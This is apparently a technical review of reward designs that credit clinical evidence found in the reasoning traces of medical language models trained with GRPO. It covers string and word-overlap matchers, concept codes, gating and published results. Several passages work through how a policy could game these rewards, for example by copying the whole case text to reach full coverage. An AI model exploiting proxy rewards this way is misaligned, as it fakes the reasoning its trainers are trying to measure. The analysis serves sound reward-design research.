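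Requiring the span to start and end at a word boundary stops "MI" from matching "vomiting" and "symptomatic" from matching "asymptomatic". But many programs treat a decimal point as a word boundary, so "creatinine of 1" would still match "creatinine of 1.9".

Negation is harder. NegEx, an older program for clinical notes, detects negated findings with three lists of trigger phrases. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* reports that 84.5% of the findings NegEx marked as negated in discharge summaries were negated, and that it caught 82.4% of all negated findings. In pathology reports, the share of marked findings that were negated ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section. An extension called ConText also looks for findings that are past, hypothetical or about someone other than the patient, according to *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients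 from free-text clinical reports*.

A developer could run such a program on each matched sentence and discard the negated ones. But *Negation's Not Solved* notes that the original test of NegEx used 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, and reasoning traces are a different kind of text. A list of triggers for hospital notes could easily miss a phrase in a trace that dismisses a diagnosis, such as "the normal troponin argues against this". The program would also need an exception for evidence that is itself negative, such as "absence of costovertebral angle tenderness".

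A correct quotation may not support the statement next to it. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 gave a word-for-word quotation for 98.0% of its clinical claims. A string search would have passed all of these quotations, but they fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. A language model judged the support, and its judgments agreed well with those of two human annotators. In one case, Claude Opus 5 claimed that a pregnant woman should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but the quotation did not include when to start. Most of the missing support was in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, so the claims were often sound but the quotations were incomplete.

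Developers can check for both false rejections and false acceptances before training. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits mathematical checkers by rewriting correct answers. A false rejection occurs when the checker rejects a rewrite with the same meaning, and a false acceptance when it accepts one with a different meaning. For evidence spans, a developer could substitute synonyms and equivalent units in one set of rewrites, then add negations or change numbers in another. Counting errors separately for each kind of rewrite, instead of computing a single error rate, would show what to fix.

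### The matcher in GLoC-EHR

*GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses a word-overlap matcher with several rules meant to prevent these errors. Its model reads coded hospital records and predicts outcomes such as death in hospital. The model lists its evidence as bullet points before the reasoning, and the matcher scores only the bullets.

Each event in the record has a short description, such as "lab: Sodium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma, low". The questions have no reference evidence of their own, and a bullet counts as supported if it matches any event in the part of the record that the model received. The matcher therefore checks whether a finding is in the record, but not whether it is needed for a sound argument.

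1. The matcher changes the text to lower case and keeps only tokens that begin with a letter, so it ignores plain numbers. It also drops function words and six generic words, including "patient" and "history". The remaining words are the content words.
2. It gives rarer words more weight. If *N* is the number of event descriptions (20,561) and df(*t*) is the number that contain word *t*, the weight is log((*N* + 1)/(df(*t*) + 1)) + 1.
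3. It treats a word as an anchor if no more than 2% of the descriptions contain it. Words for direction, such as "high" and "low", are never anchors.
4. It rejects a match if the bullet gives a direction that the event doesn't share, or if the two differ in negation or family history.
5. It accepts a match if all the content words of one text occur in the other. Otherwise, every anchor in the bullet must occur in the description, and the weighted overlap must be at least 0.55.

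If *P* and *D* are the content words of the bullet and the description, and *w*(*t*) is the weight of a word, the overlap is

$$s(P,D)=\frac{2\sum_{t\in P\cap D} w(t)}{\sum_{t\in P} w(t)+\sum_{t\in D} w(t)}$$

Shin and Kim illustrate the anchor rule with "acute on chronic renal failure" and "acute on chronic heart failure". The two phrases share three of their four content words, so if all the words had equal weight, the overlap would be 0.75, which is enough to pass. But "renal" is an anchor and the heart failure description doesn't contain it, so the matcher rejects the pair.

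The same rule causes false rejections. A bullet containing "kidney failure" doesn't match an event described as "renal failure", because the description lacks the rare word "kidney".

Shin and Kim checked the negation rule on 59,929 evidence phrases logged from the model. The word "without" had caused 30 rejections, all of them mistaken. It is part of many official names, such as those ending in "without hepatic coma", so they removed it from the list of negations, along with "not". The negation phrases they kept, such as "no evidence of" and "ruled out", caused no rejections, so they did no harm, but there is also no evidence that they catch false claims. The check did not measure the overall error rate.

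The change can also cause false matches. Under the published rules, a bullet saying "without fever" would match a recorded fever, because "fever" is the event's only content word and "without" no longer counts as a negation.

Step 5 gives credit too easily in other ways. Shin and Kim acknowledge that a bullet saying only "Sodium" gets full credit for the low sodium event above. Bullets that add unsupported detail probably get credit too. For example, "pneumonia due to Pseudomonas" contains every content word of an event described only as "pneumonia", so it would pass even if the record never named the bacterium.

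The number of supported findings also depends on the match threshold. When Shin and Kim required an overlap of at least 0.85 for every match, the trained model's average fell from 4.16 distinct supported findings to 2.73.

### Matching concepts instead of words

Another fix is to compare UMLS concept codes instead of words. Synonyms then count as the same item, while "heparin" and "warfarin" stay separate. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026) used these codes in a reward for medical question answering. Its program compares the model's response with the reference answer, not with a list of evidence for the reasoning.

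A program called scispaCy finds the codes in both texts. If *C* is the set of codes in the response and *C** is the set in the reference answer, the concept score is

$$R_{\text{concept}}=\frac{2\,|C\cap C^{*}|}{|C|+|C^{*}|}$$

If the reference has one concept and the response names that concept and one other, the score is 2/3. The full reward weights this score at 0.3, a language-model judge at 0.6, and a measure that discourages padding and repetition at 0.1.

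The judge's part of the reward appears to be flawed. The judge assigns a probability to each score from 0 to 5, and the reward is higher when those probabilities are more concentrated. The formula doesn't depend on which score they are concentrated on, although Tanna and Jindal say that it favours high scores. A response given a 0 with probability 1 would earn as much as one given a 5 with probability 1.

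The models were trained with GRPO on MedQA questions that asked for the answer in words instead of a letter, then tested on 500 held-out questions. Token F1 in the table measures word overlap between the response and the reference answer.

| Model | Training | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.680 | 0.145 |
| Phi-3-mini | GRPO, without concept score | 0.667 | 0.162 |
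| Phi-3-mini | GRPO, without judge | 0.592 | 0.143 |
| Phi-3-mini | GRPO, full reward | 0.700 | 0.202 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.570 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.2 | GRPO, full reward | 0.650 | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.775 | 0.134 |
| Qwen2.5 | GRPO, full reward | Collapsed | Collapsed |

The full reward did best on both small models, but the evidence for the concept score is weak. Without the judge, the concept score led to lower exact match than supervised fine-tuning. Adding it to the judge raised exact match by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*P* = .18). The full reward's 2-point advantage over supervised fine-tuning on Phi-3-mini was not significant either (*P* = .41).

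The gain in token F1 was clearer, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.09 for Phi-3-mini, but it is hard to interpret. A response identical to the reference has a token F1 of 1, so if 70% of responses were identical, the average would be at least 0.70. The reported average is 0.202, so "exact match" must have been a looser test, perhaps whether the response contained the answer. In that case, some of the gain in token F1 could come from shorter responses.

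The training failures are probably weak evidence about concept matching. GRPO on Qwen2.5 collapsed between steps 250 and 500 in every configuration. Tanna and Jindal blame the way their set-up applied the penalty for drifting from the original model, although the smaller models did not collapse under the same settings. PPO, the older algorithm with a second network, diverged within 31 steps in all four configurations. They attribute this to the difficulty of dividing one score for a whole response among its tokens.

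Applying this method to reference evidence would match some synonyms but not all. On a labelled clinical sample, scispaCy found 67% of the labelled codes, and 78% of the codes it assigned were correct. If a concept were worded differently in the span and the trace, and the misses were independent, scispaCy would recognise it in both only about 45% of the time.

Codes also discard information that an exact string keeps. "Ejection fraction of 60%" and "ejection fraction of 30%" contain the same concept, and so do "myocardial infarction" and "no myocardial infarction". A developer would have to check numbers and negation separately.

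## From matched strings to a training signal

Let *n* be the number of items of reference evidence for a question and *k* the number that the program finds in the trace. The evidence coverage is *k*/*n*, and the simplest way to use it is to add it to the answer reward:

$$R = C + w\,\frac{k}{n}$$

*C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight *w* sets the value of full coverage relative to a right answer. Strict matching and word overlap use the same formula and differ only in what counts as finding an item.

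### Two worked groups

Suppose the policy writes four outputs for the heart failure case above, which has four evidence spans, and that *w* is 0.5.

| Output | Answer | Spans found | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 4 of 4 | 1.5 | +1.26 | +1 |
| B | Right | 1 of 4 | 1.125 | +0.63 | +1 |
| C | Wrong | 3 of 4 | 0.375 | −0.63 | −1 |
| D | Wrong | 0 of 4 | 0 | −1.26 | −1 |

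The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.593, so A's advantage is (1.5 − 0.75)/0.593, or 1.26. An answer-only reward would give A and B the same score, but with coverage added, A's advantage is twice B's. Both right answers still rank above both wrong ones, as they would for any *w* below 1, because a wrong answer earns at most *w* and a right one at least 1.

A wrong answer can still receive a positive advantage if most of the other outputs score lower. If one output is right but matches no evidence spans, another is wrong but matches all four spans, and the other two are wrong and match none, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.375, so the wrong answer that matches all four spans has an advantage of +0.30, and training makes it more likely.

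The effect is larger when every answer is wrong. Suppose the four outputs have coverage of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. An answer-only reward gives them all 0, and the policy learns nothing from them. With coverage, the rewards are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This may help a policy that quotes the right findings but does not yet draw the right diagnosis from them. But the top-scoring output could have copied the whole case and then wrongly diagnosed asthma, and its advantage is larger than the one A received for a right answer with full evidence.

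Lowering the weight would not help here. With a *w* of 0.01, the differences between the rewards shrink by a factor of 50, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that two outputs with rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 2. The weight also cancels when every answer is right, so even if a developer chooses a small *w* to make coverage only break ties, coverage will determine the whole update in every group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

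The *GDPO* method normalises each reward separately, multiplies the advantages by their weights, adds them, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. In the all-wrong group, the top output's advantage before rescaling would be 0.5 × 1.41, or about +0.71, so the weight affects the advantage again. In tests on tool use, where a model has to write correct calls to other software, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.81% accuracy with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO over five runs. With GRPO minus the division by the standard deviation, the model scored 29.26% and never learned the required format.

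### Rewarding evidence only when the answer is right

Developers can instead make the evidence reward conditional on the answer, which they call gating:

$$R = C\left(1 + w\,\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

In the first group, the rewards become 1.5, 1.125, 0 and 0, and the advantages about +1.26, +0.70, −0.98 and −0.98. A still scores higher than B, but C no longer gains from its three spans. In the all-wrong group, every reward is 0, so training doesn't push the policy towards the recitation, but it doesn't reward partial progress either. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a model to search for visual information, uses a similar gate and has the same limitation. When every answer in a group is right, its gate still gives a useful signal because it can rank the outputs by search quality.

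How much the gate hinders learning depends on how often the policy is right. Guessing usually produces at least one right answer in a group of multiple-choice outputs, but lucky guesses are far rarer in free-text diagnosis, and a policy that strongly favours a wrong answer can get every output wrong in either format. *What Broke & Why* warns that a strict gate on a very hard task leaves the policy with nothing to learn from at the start. It recommends a smooth gate, which multiplies the other rewards by *f*·σ(*f*), where *f* is a graded score for the answer and σ is the logistic function. The factor is 0 when *f* is 0, about 0.31 when *f* is 0.5, and about 0.73 when *f* is 1. On multiple-choice questions *f* can only be 0 or 1, so this gate would be no softer than an ordinary one. The guide also recommends the smooth gate because it keeps the reward differentiable, which GRPO does not require.

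Shin and Kim found another way to learn from groups whose answers are all the same. Alongside GRPO, they train GLoC-EHR directly to give the correct answer a higher probability at the point where the model states its answer. This gives a signal about correctness even if all the sampled answers are wrong.

The most direct test of gating comes from mathematics. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) used a language model to grade each output's reasoning from 1 to 5. A wrong answer earned 0, and a right one earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning. Accuracy was 45.65% with this gate, 41.30% with a softer gate that allowed wrong answers some reward, and 39.13% with no gate. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers received a reasoning grade of 3 or more. The ranking is plausible, but the dataset has only 151 problems, and 105 were used for training. On the remaining 46, the gap between the full gate and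 no gate is about three problems. The grader also judged meaning, so wrong answers could score well at a quite different rate under string matching.

Another approach keeps the process reward for wrong outputs but compares them only with other wrong outputs. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres the process scores separately for right and wrong outputs, so the scores cannot raise wrong outputs as a group relative to right ones. Removing this step reduced accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 74.92% to 67.78%. But centring coverage in this way would not fix the example where all four outputs are wrong, because subtracting the same number from all four rewards leaves their advantages unchanged.

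The reward for a correct answer can also depend on the evidence. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a model to check claims, and it withholds part of the reward for a correct "support" or "refute" verdict if the model has found less than 50% of the reference evidence. This guards against lucky guesses, but it would also reduce the reward for some well-reasoned diagnoses if the evidence list were incomplete.

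Even if matched evidence earns a reward only when the answer is right, a policy can still copy the entire case before answering. Preventing that requires a separate penalty for copying or a limit on how much text can count as evidence.

### Weights, caps and thresholds

There is no standard way to weight the answer against the reasoning and evidence behind it. The gene-and-disease system from Lee and colleagues weights the verdict and the process equally. *EvidenceRL* (2026) gives correctness a weight of 1 and grounding a weight of 2. It measures grounding with an entailment model, a classifier that labels one text as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards another. *StructReward* (2026), for reasoning about images and text, gives 0.25 for a right answer, up to 0.75 more for steps that match a reference, and a small bonus for consistency. The steps earn nothing if the answer is wrong.

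*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tested what an evidence term adds on tasks where a model must find the best explanation for a set of observations. Its full reward covers correctness, evidence coverage, and whether the reasoning connects evidence and explanation in the right direction. Removing the direction term lowered the average score from 52.1% to 50.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 54.1% to 51.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding coverage to correctness helped both models, and adding the direction term helped them further.

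The weights assigned to rewards can be misleading when one reward is easier to earn than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded models for correct mathematics and for short outputs. The models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often outputs ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. On a hard mathematics competition, this change raised accuracy under GRPO from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of over-long outputs from 2.1% to 29.2%. Copying a phrase from the prompt is probably also easier than making a diagnosis, so a policy could reach full coverage long before its answers improve.

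A cap stops the evidence reward from rising beyond a certain coverage. If the cap in the heart failure case were 0.75, a trace that used three spans and reasoned from swollen ankles instead of breathlessness would earn the same evidence reward as one that used all four. The policy would also have less reason to recite a fourth span it did not need. A threshold instead withholds the evidence reward until coverage reaches a set level. With a threshold of 0.75, traces with no spans and traces with two would earn the same, so the policy could not learn to go from none to two.

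Coverage also ignores everything in the trace that is not on the list. Shin and Kim's word-overlap reward deals with this by dividing by the number of findings the model cites:

$$r_{\text{evid}} = 2S-1, \qquad S=\frac{1}{\max(m,4)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i$$

Here *m* is the number of bullet points. The credit ξ_i for a supported finding is 1 minus the fraction of training records that contain it, so a routine blood test earns little. Unsupported and repeated findings earn 0. Suppose the model lists one supported finding that occurs in 10% of records, another that occurs in 80%, and a third that is not in the record. The credits are 0.9, 0.2 and 0, which makes *S* 0.275 and the reward −0.45. Without the minimum of four in the denominator, a model could score well by listing only its safest finding. The first bullet alone would then earn 0.8 instead of −0.55.

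*TrustMed-RL* (2026), a system for clinical diagnosis, adjusts the reward for the final diagnosis according to how many of the available imaging records have yielded a specialist report during the consultation. Ordering or viewing an image does not count, and there is no separate reward for gathering evidence. In one type of training case, the diagnosis reward cannot exceed 0.40 unless the model has obtained reports from all the expected imaging records. The system counts records rather than matching strings, but a developer could adjust the reward for a final answer in the same way, using the share of evidence strings matched.

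### One score for many sentences

A program that finds three spans also records where each one is in the trace. GRPO discards this information because it gives every token in an output the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that if an output succeeds because of a single correct step, training reinforces its preamble and filler as strongly as that step. In output A, a false statement about the patient's kidneys would get the same +1.26 as the sentence about the ejection fraction.

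The problem is less severe over many outputs. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, as groups become very large, the average GRPO update points in the same direction as the update from a method with a separate estimate for each token. Filler occurs in good and bad outputs alike, so its positive and negative advantages tend to cancel, while a sentence that makes success more likely occurs more often in good outputs. But with only five to sixteen outputs per question, each update is noisy.

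The averaging also credits whatever raises the reward, even if it isn't good reasoning. If copying a span increases coverage, the policy learns to copy it, whether or not the argument uses it. More samples would only make it learn this more reliably.

In *MAVEN*, Gao and Marttinen assign separate advantages to different parts of an output. Their model can add a piece of evidence to a list, drop one, link two together, or answer. The algorithm compares each action with others of the same type in the group and applies the result only to that action's tokens. If the model adds a misleading passage and later drops it, the addition can have a negative advantage and the removal a positive one. A developer could similarly apply the advantage for a matched span only to the sentence containing it. The false statement about the kidneys would then not receive that advantage, but the training would reinforce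 quotation more directly.

### Why answers alone may not teach a model to find evidence

In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) give a mathematical argument for rewarding evidence separately. They divide a long document into numbered passages, and the model lists the ones it considers relevant before answering a question about the document. They assume that the expected answer reward depends only on which essential passages are listed, and that adding an essential passage never lowers that reward.

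In the simplest case, the answer reward rises by δ only if the model lists every essential passage. Let *q* be the probability that it does so and *p*_j the probability that it lists passage *j*. Training adjusts a score *s*_j that makes the model more or less likely to choose that passage, and the strength of the signal is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}}]}{\partial s_j}=\delta\,q\,(1-p_j)$$

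Suppose there are four essential passages and the model lists each with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. Then *q* is 0.0001, and if δ is 1, the signal is 0.00009. Listing one essential passage almost never helps, because the model almost never lists the other three as well. If the model also receives a reward of α for each essential passage it lists, the signal grows by α*p*_j(1 − *p*_j). When α is 0.1, this adds 0.009, which is 100 times the signal from the answer.

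Chen and colleagues also give a general bound for cases where some of the evidence earns partial reward. They present it as covering models that tend to choose certain passages together, but their proof leaves out a term that is zero only when the choices are independent. If a model nearly always chose two essential passages together, with a probability of 0.1, the signal would be close to 0.09, but the bound would put it at no more than about 0.009. The simple formula above does not require independence, so the basic argument still holds, and the signal is weak whenever the model rarely finds the full set.

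The argument applies better to a long hospital record than to an exam question. A short vignette presents all its findings to the model, which can often guess the right option without citing any of them.

The *LongRLVR* reward compares the listed passages with the reference list. Coverage alone would pay the model for listing every passage, so Chen and colleagues use a score that also includes precision, the share of listed passages that are essential. If *P* is the precision and *K* the coverage, the score is

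$$F=\frac{5PK}{4P+K}$$

This gives more weight to coverage than to precision. If four of 64 passages are essential, listing all 64 scores 0.25, while listing the right four plus four others scores 0.83. The total reward is

$$R=r_{\text{ans}}+0.1\,F+0.9\,r_{\text{ans}}F$$

When the answer reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a right answer earns between 1 and 2, while a wrong answer with perfect evidence earns only 0.1. Evidence therefore counts mostly when the answer is right. Under GRPO, however, evidence affects training on wrong answers more than the 0.1 suggests, because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, and the 0.1 factor cancels when every answer in the group is wrong.

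For training, Chen and colleagues collected 46,000 questions about books, scientific papers and computer code. A large language model wrote the questions, identified the essential passages and rated the results. The team kept only the best-rated question for each document, then trained three models using GRPO with eight outputs per question. The table gives average accuracy on three long-document tests.

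| Model | Reward | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Before training | 62.77 | 30.4 | 49.31 |
| | Answer only | 67.80 | 32.4 | 49.62 |
| | Answer and evidence | 80.33 | 36.2 | 53.23 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Before training | 65.00 | 33.0 | 66.45 |
| | Answer only | 66.90 | 32.4 | 69.27 |
| | Answer and evidence | 78.67 | 38.6 | 79.22 |
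| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Before training | 75.20 | 40.2 | 73.55 |
| | Answer only | 73.17 | 39.8 | 72.33 |
| | Answer and evidence | 88.90 | 46.5 | 78.42 |

The evidence reward helped every model on every test, while answer-only training made the largest model slightly worse. During answer-only training, the share of essential passages that the 7-billion-parameter model found soon stopped rising. With only the evidence reward, the model found the passages and at first improved on LongBench v2, but its performance later declined. Chen and colleagues also varied the fraction of the evidence reward that wrong answers could still earn. A fraction of 0.1 worked better than none (a full gate) or all of it (no gate). This gives some reason to avoid a completely strict gate, at least when finding the evidence is the hard part.

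When Gao and Marttinen added a reward for the right passages to answer-only training, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 38.8 to 40.1 on LongBench v2, a smaller gain than the rise from 39.8 to 46.5 in *LongRLVR*. They used 9,000 training questions, a different version of the model and a different evidence score, so the reason for the gap is unclear. *MAVEN*, with its separate advantages, reached 43.5. It also scores evidence by how much it helps another model predict the answer, so the improvement does not come from the separate advantages alone.

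None of these systems searched for strings in a reasoning trace. A passage number is either on the reference list or not, so checking it avoids the problems of synonyms and negation. The *LongRLVR* results therefore support rewarding the selection of evidence, but they do not show that strict matching would work as well in medical prose.

### Dense rewards for clinical agents

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz built three simulators in which the model has to ask for the evidence. The simulators cover repeat prescriptions, urgent diagnosis and blood thinner dosing. At each turn, the model either asks about one finding or commits to an action. Its final score is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 per question. Because Murphy and Saenz set all the probabilities, they could compute the best strategy exactly.

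They trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model by GRPO, first with the final score as the only reward. A second version also earned credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition:

$$R = U - 0.03\,n_{\text{asks}} + \lambda\sum_t (H_{t-1}-H_t)$$

*U* is the value of the action, *n*_asks is the number of questions, and *H*_t is the uncertainty (entropy) that remains after question *t*. A repeated question earns no credit. Murphy and Saenz call this version credit-assignment GRPO, but it still gives the whole dialogue one reward. The sum equals the initial uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, so the update does not identify which question was useful.

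They tested the diagnosis models on 60 new cases, without the extra credit. In the table, a case counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts scored within 0.03 of the best strategy. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs, and ± marks a standard deviation.

| Measure | Before training | Final score only | With credit for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.251 | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.313 ± 0.024 |
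| Moderate-risk cases solved | 26% | 38% ± 18 | 67% ± 10 |
| High-risk cases solved | 50% | 33% ± 29 | 50% ± 0 |
| Questions per case | 2.5 | 1.82 | 2.08 |

The clearest gain was on the 35 moderate-risk cases. The average score improved modestly, and the ranges for the two rewards overlapped. There were only two high-risk cases, so the percentages for them reflect one case that one of the three outcome-only runs failed to solve. Both kinds of training made the model ask fewer questions, although the best strategy asks an average of 3.9.

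In the dosing simulator, the number of questions the model asked was sensitive to the weight λ. It averaged 1.40 questions with no credit, 1.24 with a λ of 0.03, 2.67 with 0.1, and 4.10 with 0.2, while the best strategy averages 2.77. Murphy and Saenz had predicted a suitable λ by comparing the penalty for a question with its typical benefit. A useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33, so its credit offsets the 0.03 penalty only if λ is at least about 0.09. With a λ of 0.1, the model asked close to the best number of questions but did not make better decisions, scoring −0.036 on average, slightly below the −0.012 with no credit. These were single runs on a task where even the best strategy gained little from asking questions.

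In the prescription simulator, the model had already learned to ask carefully from supervised training. GRPO raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 when the reward was the final score alone, and to 0.415 when the reward also included credit for questions. But on high-risk cases, the score fell from 0.195 to 0.032 with the final score alone and to 0.043 with the added credit. The model had learned to ask fewer questions, and the added credit did little to prevent this.

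This credit relies on exact probabilities that a developer would not have for real patients or examination questions. Evidence matching is easier to apply because it needs only a list, but it gives every item the same value unless the developer assigns separate weights. Without those weights, a model would get the same reward for matching "exertional breathlessness" as for matching the ejection fraction, even if one of them was far more useful in establishing the diagnosis.

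## What training with string and word-overlap rewards has achieved

No published medical study seems to have tested word-for-word evidence matching as a reward. Medical researchers have instead rewarded word overlap, shared concepts or judgements of meaning. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one for its answers alone and the other for both its answers and exact evidence spans in its reasoning trace. Clinicians would then compare the reasoning.

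Shin and Kim match words in a list of evidence bullets and don't score the reasoning prose. Tanna and Jindal reward medical concepts that a response shares with the reference answer. Besides the MedQA results above, they trained models on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. Token F1 was 22% higher than after supervised fine-tuning for Phi-3-mini and 17% higher for Llama 3.2. A language-model judge supplied most of the reward, so these gains can't be attributed to concept overlap alone.

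Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Clinical Text Generation for Acute Care*, used GRPO to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: listing a patient's diagnoses, planning treatment and writing discharge instructions. Their diagnosis reward compares the model's list with the recorded diagnoses and accepts synonyms such as "MI" for "myocardial infarction". It does not check the reasoning for evidence. According to the documentation published with their code, GPT-4.1 is the judge behind this reward, but training runs don't need access to it, so it is unclear how the program recognised synonyms during training.

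### Exact names in a search agent's thoughts

The closest test of strict matching comes from web search. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained agents that alternate between writing a thought and calling a search tool. Programs generated the training questions by replacing the names of people, places or works with vague descriptions. For example, a question might ask who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. The agent has to work out that the actor is Leonardo DiCaprio and the film is *Titanic*. Those hidden names serve as the reference evidence.

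A name counts only if its full phrase occurs as an exact string in one of the agent's thoughts. Let γ_i be the share of the names that output *i* mentions, and γ_max the highest share in its group. The reward is

$$R_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \alpha\,\gamma_i/\gamma_{\max} & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\ 0 & \text{if the output breaks the format or runs too long}\end{cases}$$

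where α is a constant between 0 and 1. This method, E-GRPO, uses the evidence only to rank wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 even if the reasoning mentions none of the names, so E-GRPO does nothing about right answers reached by bad reasoning. When every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by γ_max gives the best output the full α even if it found just one name out of ten.

Zhao and colleagues first checked whether finding the names is correlated with answering correctly. They ran an agent eight times on each question and compared its successful and failed attempts. The successful attempts mentioned more of the names on 1,939 questions and fewer on 487. We would expect this if an agent usually has to identify the names to reach the answer, but it doesn't show that mentioning them causes success.

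The training experiment is more informative because it compares E-GRPO with ordinary GRPO. On seven question-answering tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2% after supervised training, 61.4% after GRPO with an answer reward, and 64.2% after E-GRPO. E-GRPO beat GRPO on six of the tests, by up to 4.5 percentage points, and trailed by 0.2 points on the seventh. The model trained with E-GRPO also made fewer tool calls.

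An exact string match can give a useful training signal, at least for names, which vary less in wording than clinical findings do. The names also don't appear in the questions, so the agent can't earn the reward by repeating the question, whereas a policy could earn it on most medical cases by repeating the case text.

*The Answer Lies Within* (2025) trains models to identify the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence and explain their choice. A program counts how many phrases from a pre-built dictionary occur in the explanation, but adds this to the reward only when the prediction is correct. This is closer to the purpose of evidence matching in medicine than rewarding phrases only when the prediction is wrong, because it separates right answers with relevant explanations from right answers without them.

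### Word overlap with knowledge-graph paths

Kansal and Jha ran the most detailed medical experiment with a lexical reward. Their 24,660 training questions came from the method of Dedhia and colleagues, which builds questions from paths through a knowledge graph. The training paths had one to three steps. Kansal and Jha first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate reasoning traces for 19,660 of the questions, then trained it with GRPO on the other 5,000.

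The reward has two parts. The first depends on the answer:

$$R_{\text{bin}}=\begin{cases}0.1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

For the second, a program turns the reasoning trace into a set of words, *T*(*r*), and the names of the concepts on the path into another set, *T*(*P*). Coverage is the share of the path's words that occur anywhere in the trace:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|T(r)\cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}$$

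$$R_{\text{path}}=\min\big(1.2\times\text{coverage}+0.3\times\mathbf{1}[\text{at least two words match}],\ 1.5\big)$$

The bold **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The program reduces the path reward when the text is repetitive, then adds the two parts together.

This is word overlap, not an exact substring match, so the words can occur in any order and in different sentences.

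The path described earlier, from pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis to pulmonary hypertension to nitric oxide, contains six different words. A trace that includes the first two concepts matches four of them and scores 1.2 × 4/6 + 0.3, or 1.1. A trace that includes only pulmonary hypertension matches two and scores 0.7. The formula counts words, so a single two-word name is enough for the 0.3 bonus, although Kansal and Jha describe the bonus as requiring two different concepts. The score also doesn't depend on the relation between the concepts, so a trace would score the same whether it had nitric oxide causing pulmonary hypertension or treating it.

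Before any penalty for repetition, the constants give these totals:

| Answer | No path words in the trace | All path words in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | −1 | 0.5 |

A wrong answer with coverage above two-thirds therefore earns more than a right answer with none. This is probably rare, because a trace that discusses the case at all will usually contain at least two of the path's words and so earn the 0.3 bonus. When both outputs have the bonus, the wrong one earns more only if its coverage is more than 0.92 higher, which is impossible unless the path has at least 25 different words.

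Coverage still had a large influence on training. Kansal and Jha sampled only two outputs per question, to save memory. With two outputs, the size of the gap between their rewards cancels out, so all that matters is which output scores higher. When both answers are right or both are wrong, coverage and repetition decide this. Their 8-billion-parameter model answered about 71% of test questions correctly before GRPO. If its accuracy on the training questions was similar, both outputs were right or both were wrong in at least 59% of pairs.

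### Results on the graph-based test

The test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions covering 15 categories of disease. Its paths have two to five steps, so the longest are longer than any in the training data. Kansal and Jha compared their 14-billion-parameter model with a copy trained on all 24,660 questions with supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Measure | Supervised only | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
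| All questions | 75.95% | 83.62% |
| Hardest questions (level 5 of 5) | 48.93% | 56.75% |
| All questions, wrong options shuffled | 74.91% | 82.45% |

The advantage was 7.5 percentage points on four-step questions and 11.1 points on five-step questions, where the trained model reached 89.33%. The model also outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then two of the leading general models, on the longer paths. Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts.

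The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The supervised model had no reinforcement learning, so the 7.67-point gap includes any gain GRPO would have produced with an answer reward alone. The 14-billion-parameter model had no such baseline, but the 8-billion-parameter model used in preliminary tests did. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on ICD-Bench after GRPO on 5,000 questions, with and without supervised fine-tuning first.

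| Reward during GRPO | No supervised training first | Supervised training first |
|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | 64.98% | 70.86% |
| Answer only (1 or 0) | 69.36% | 79.46% |
| Answer only (0.1 or −1) | Not reported | 79.54% |
| Path only | Not reported | 79.29% |
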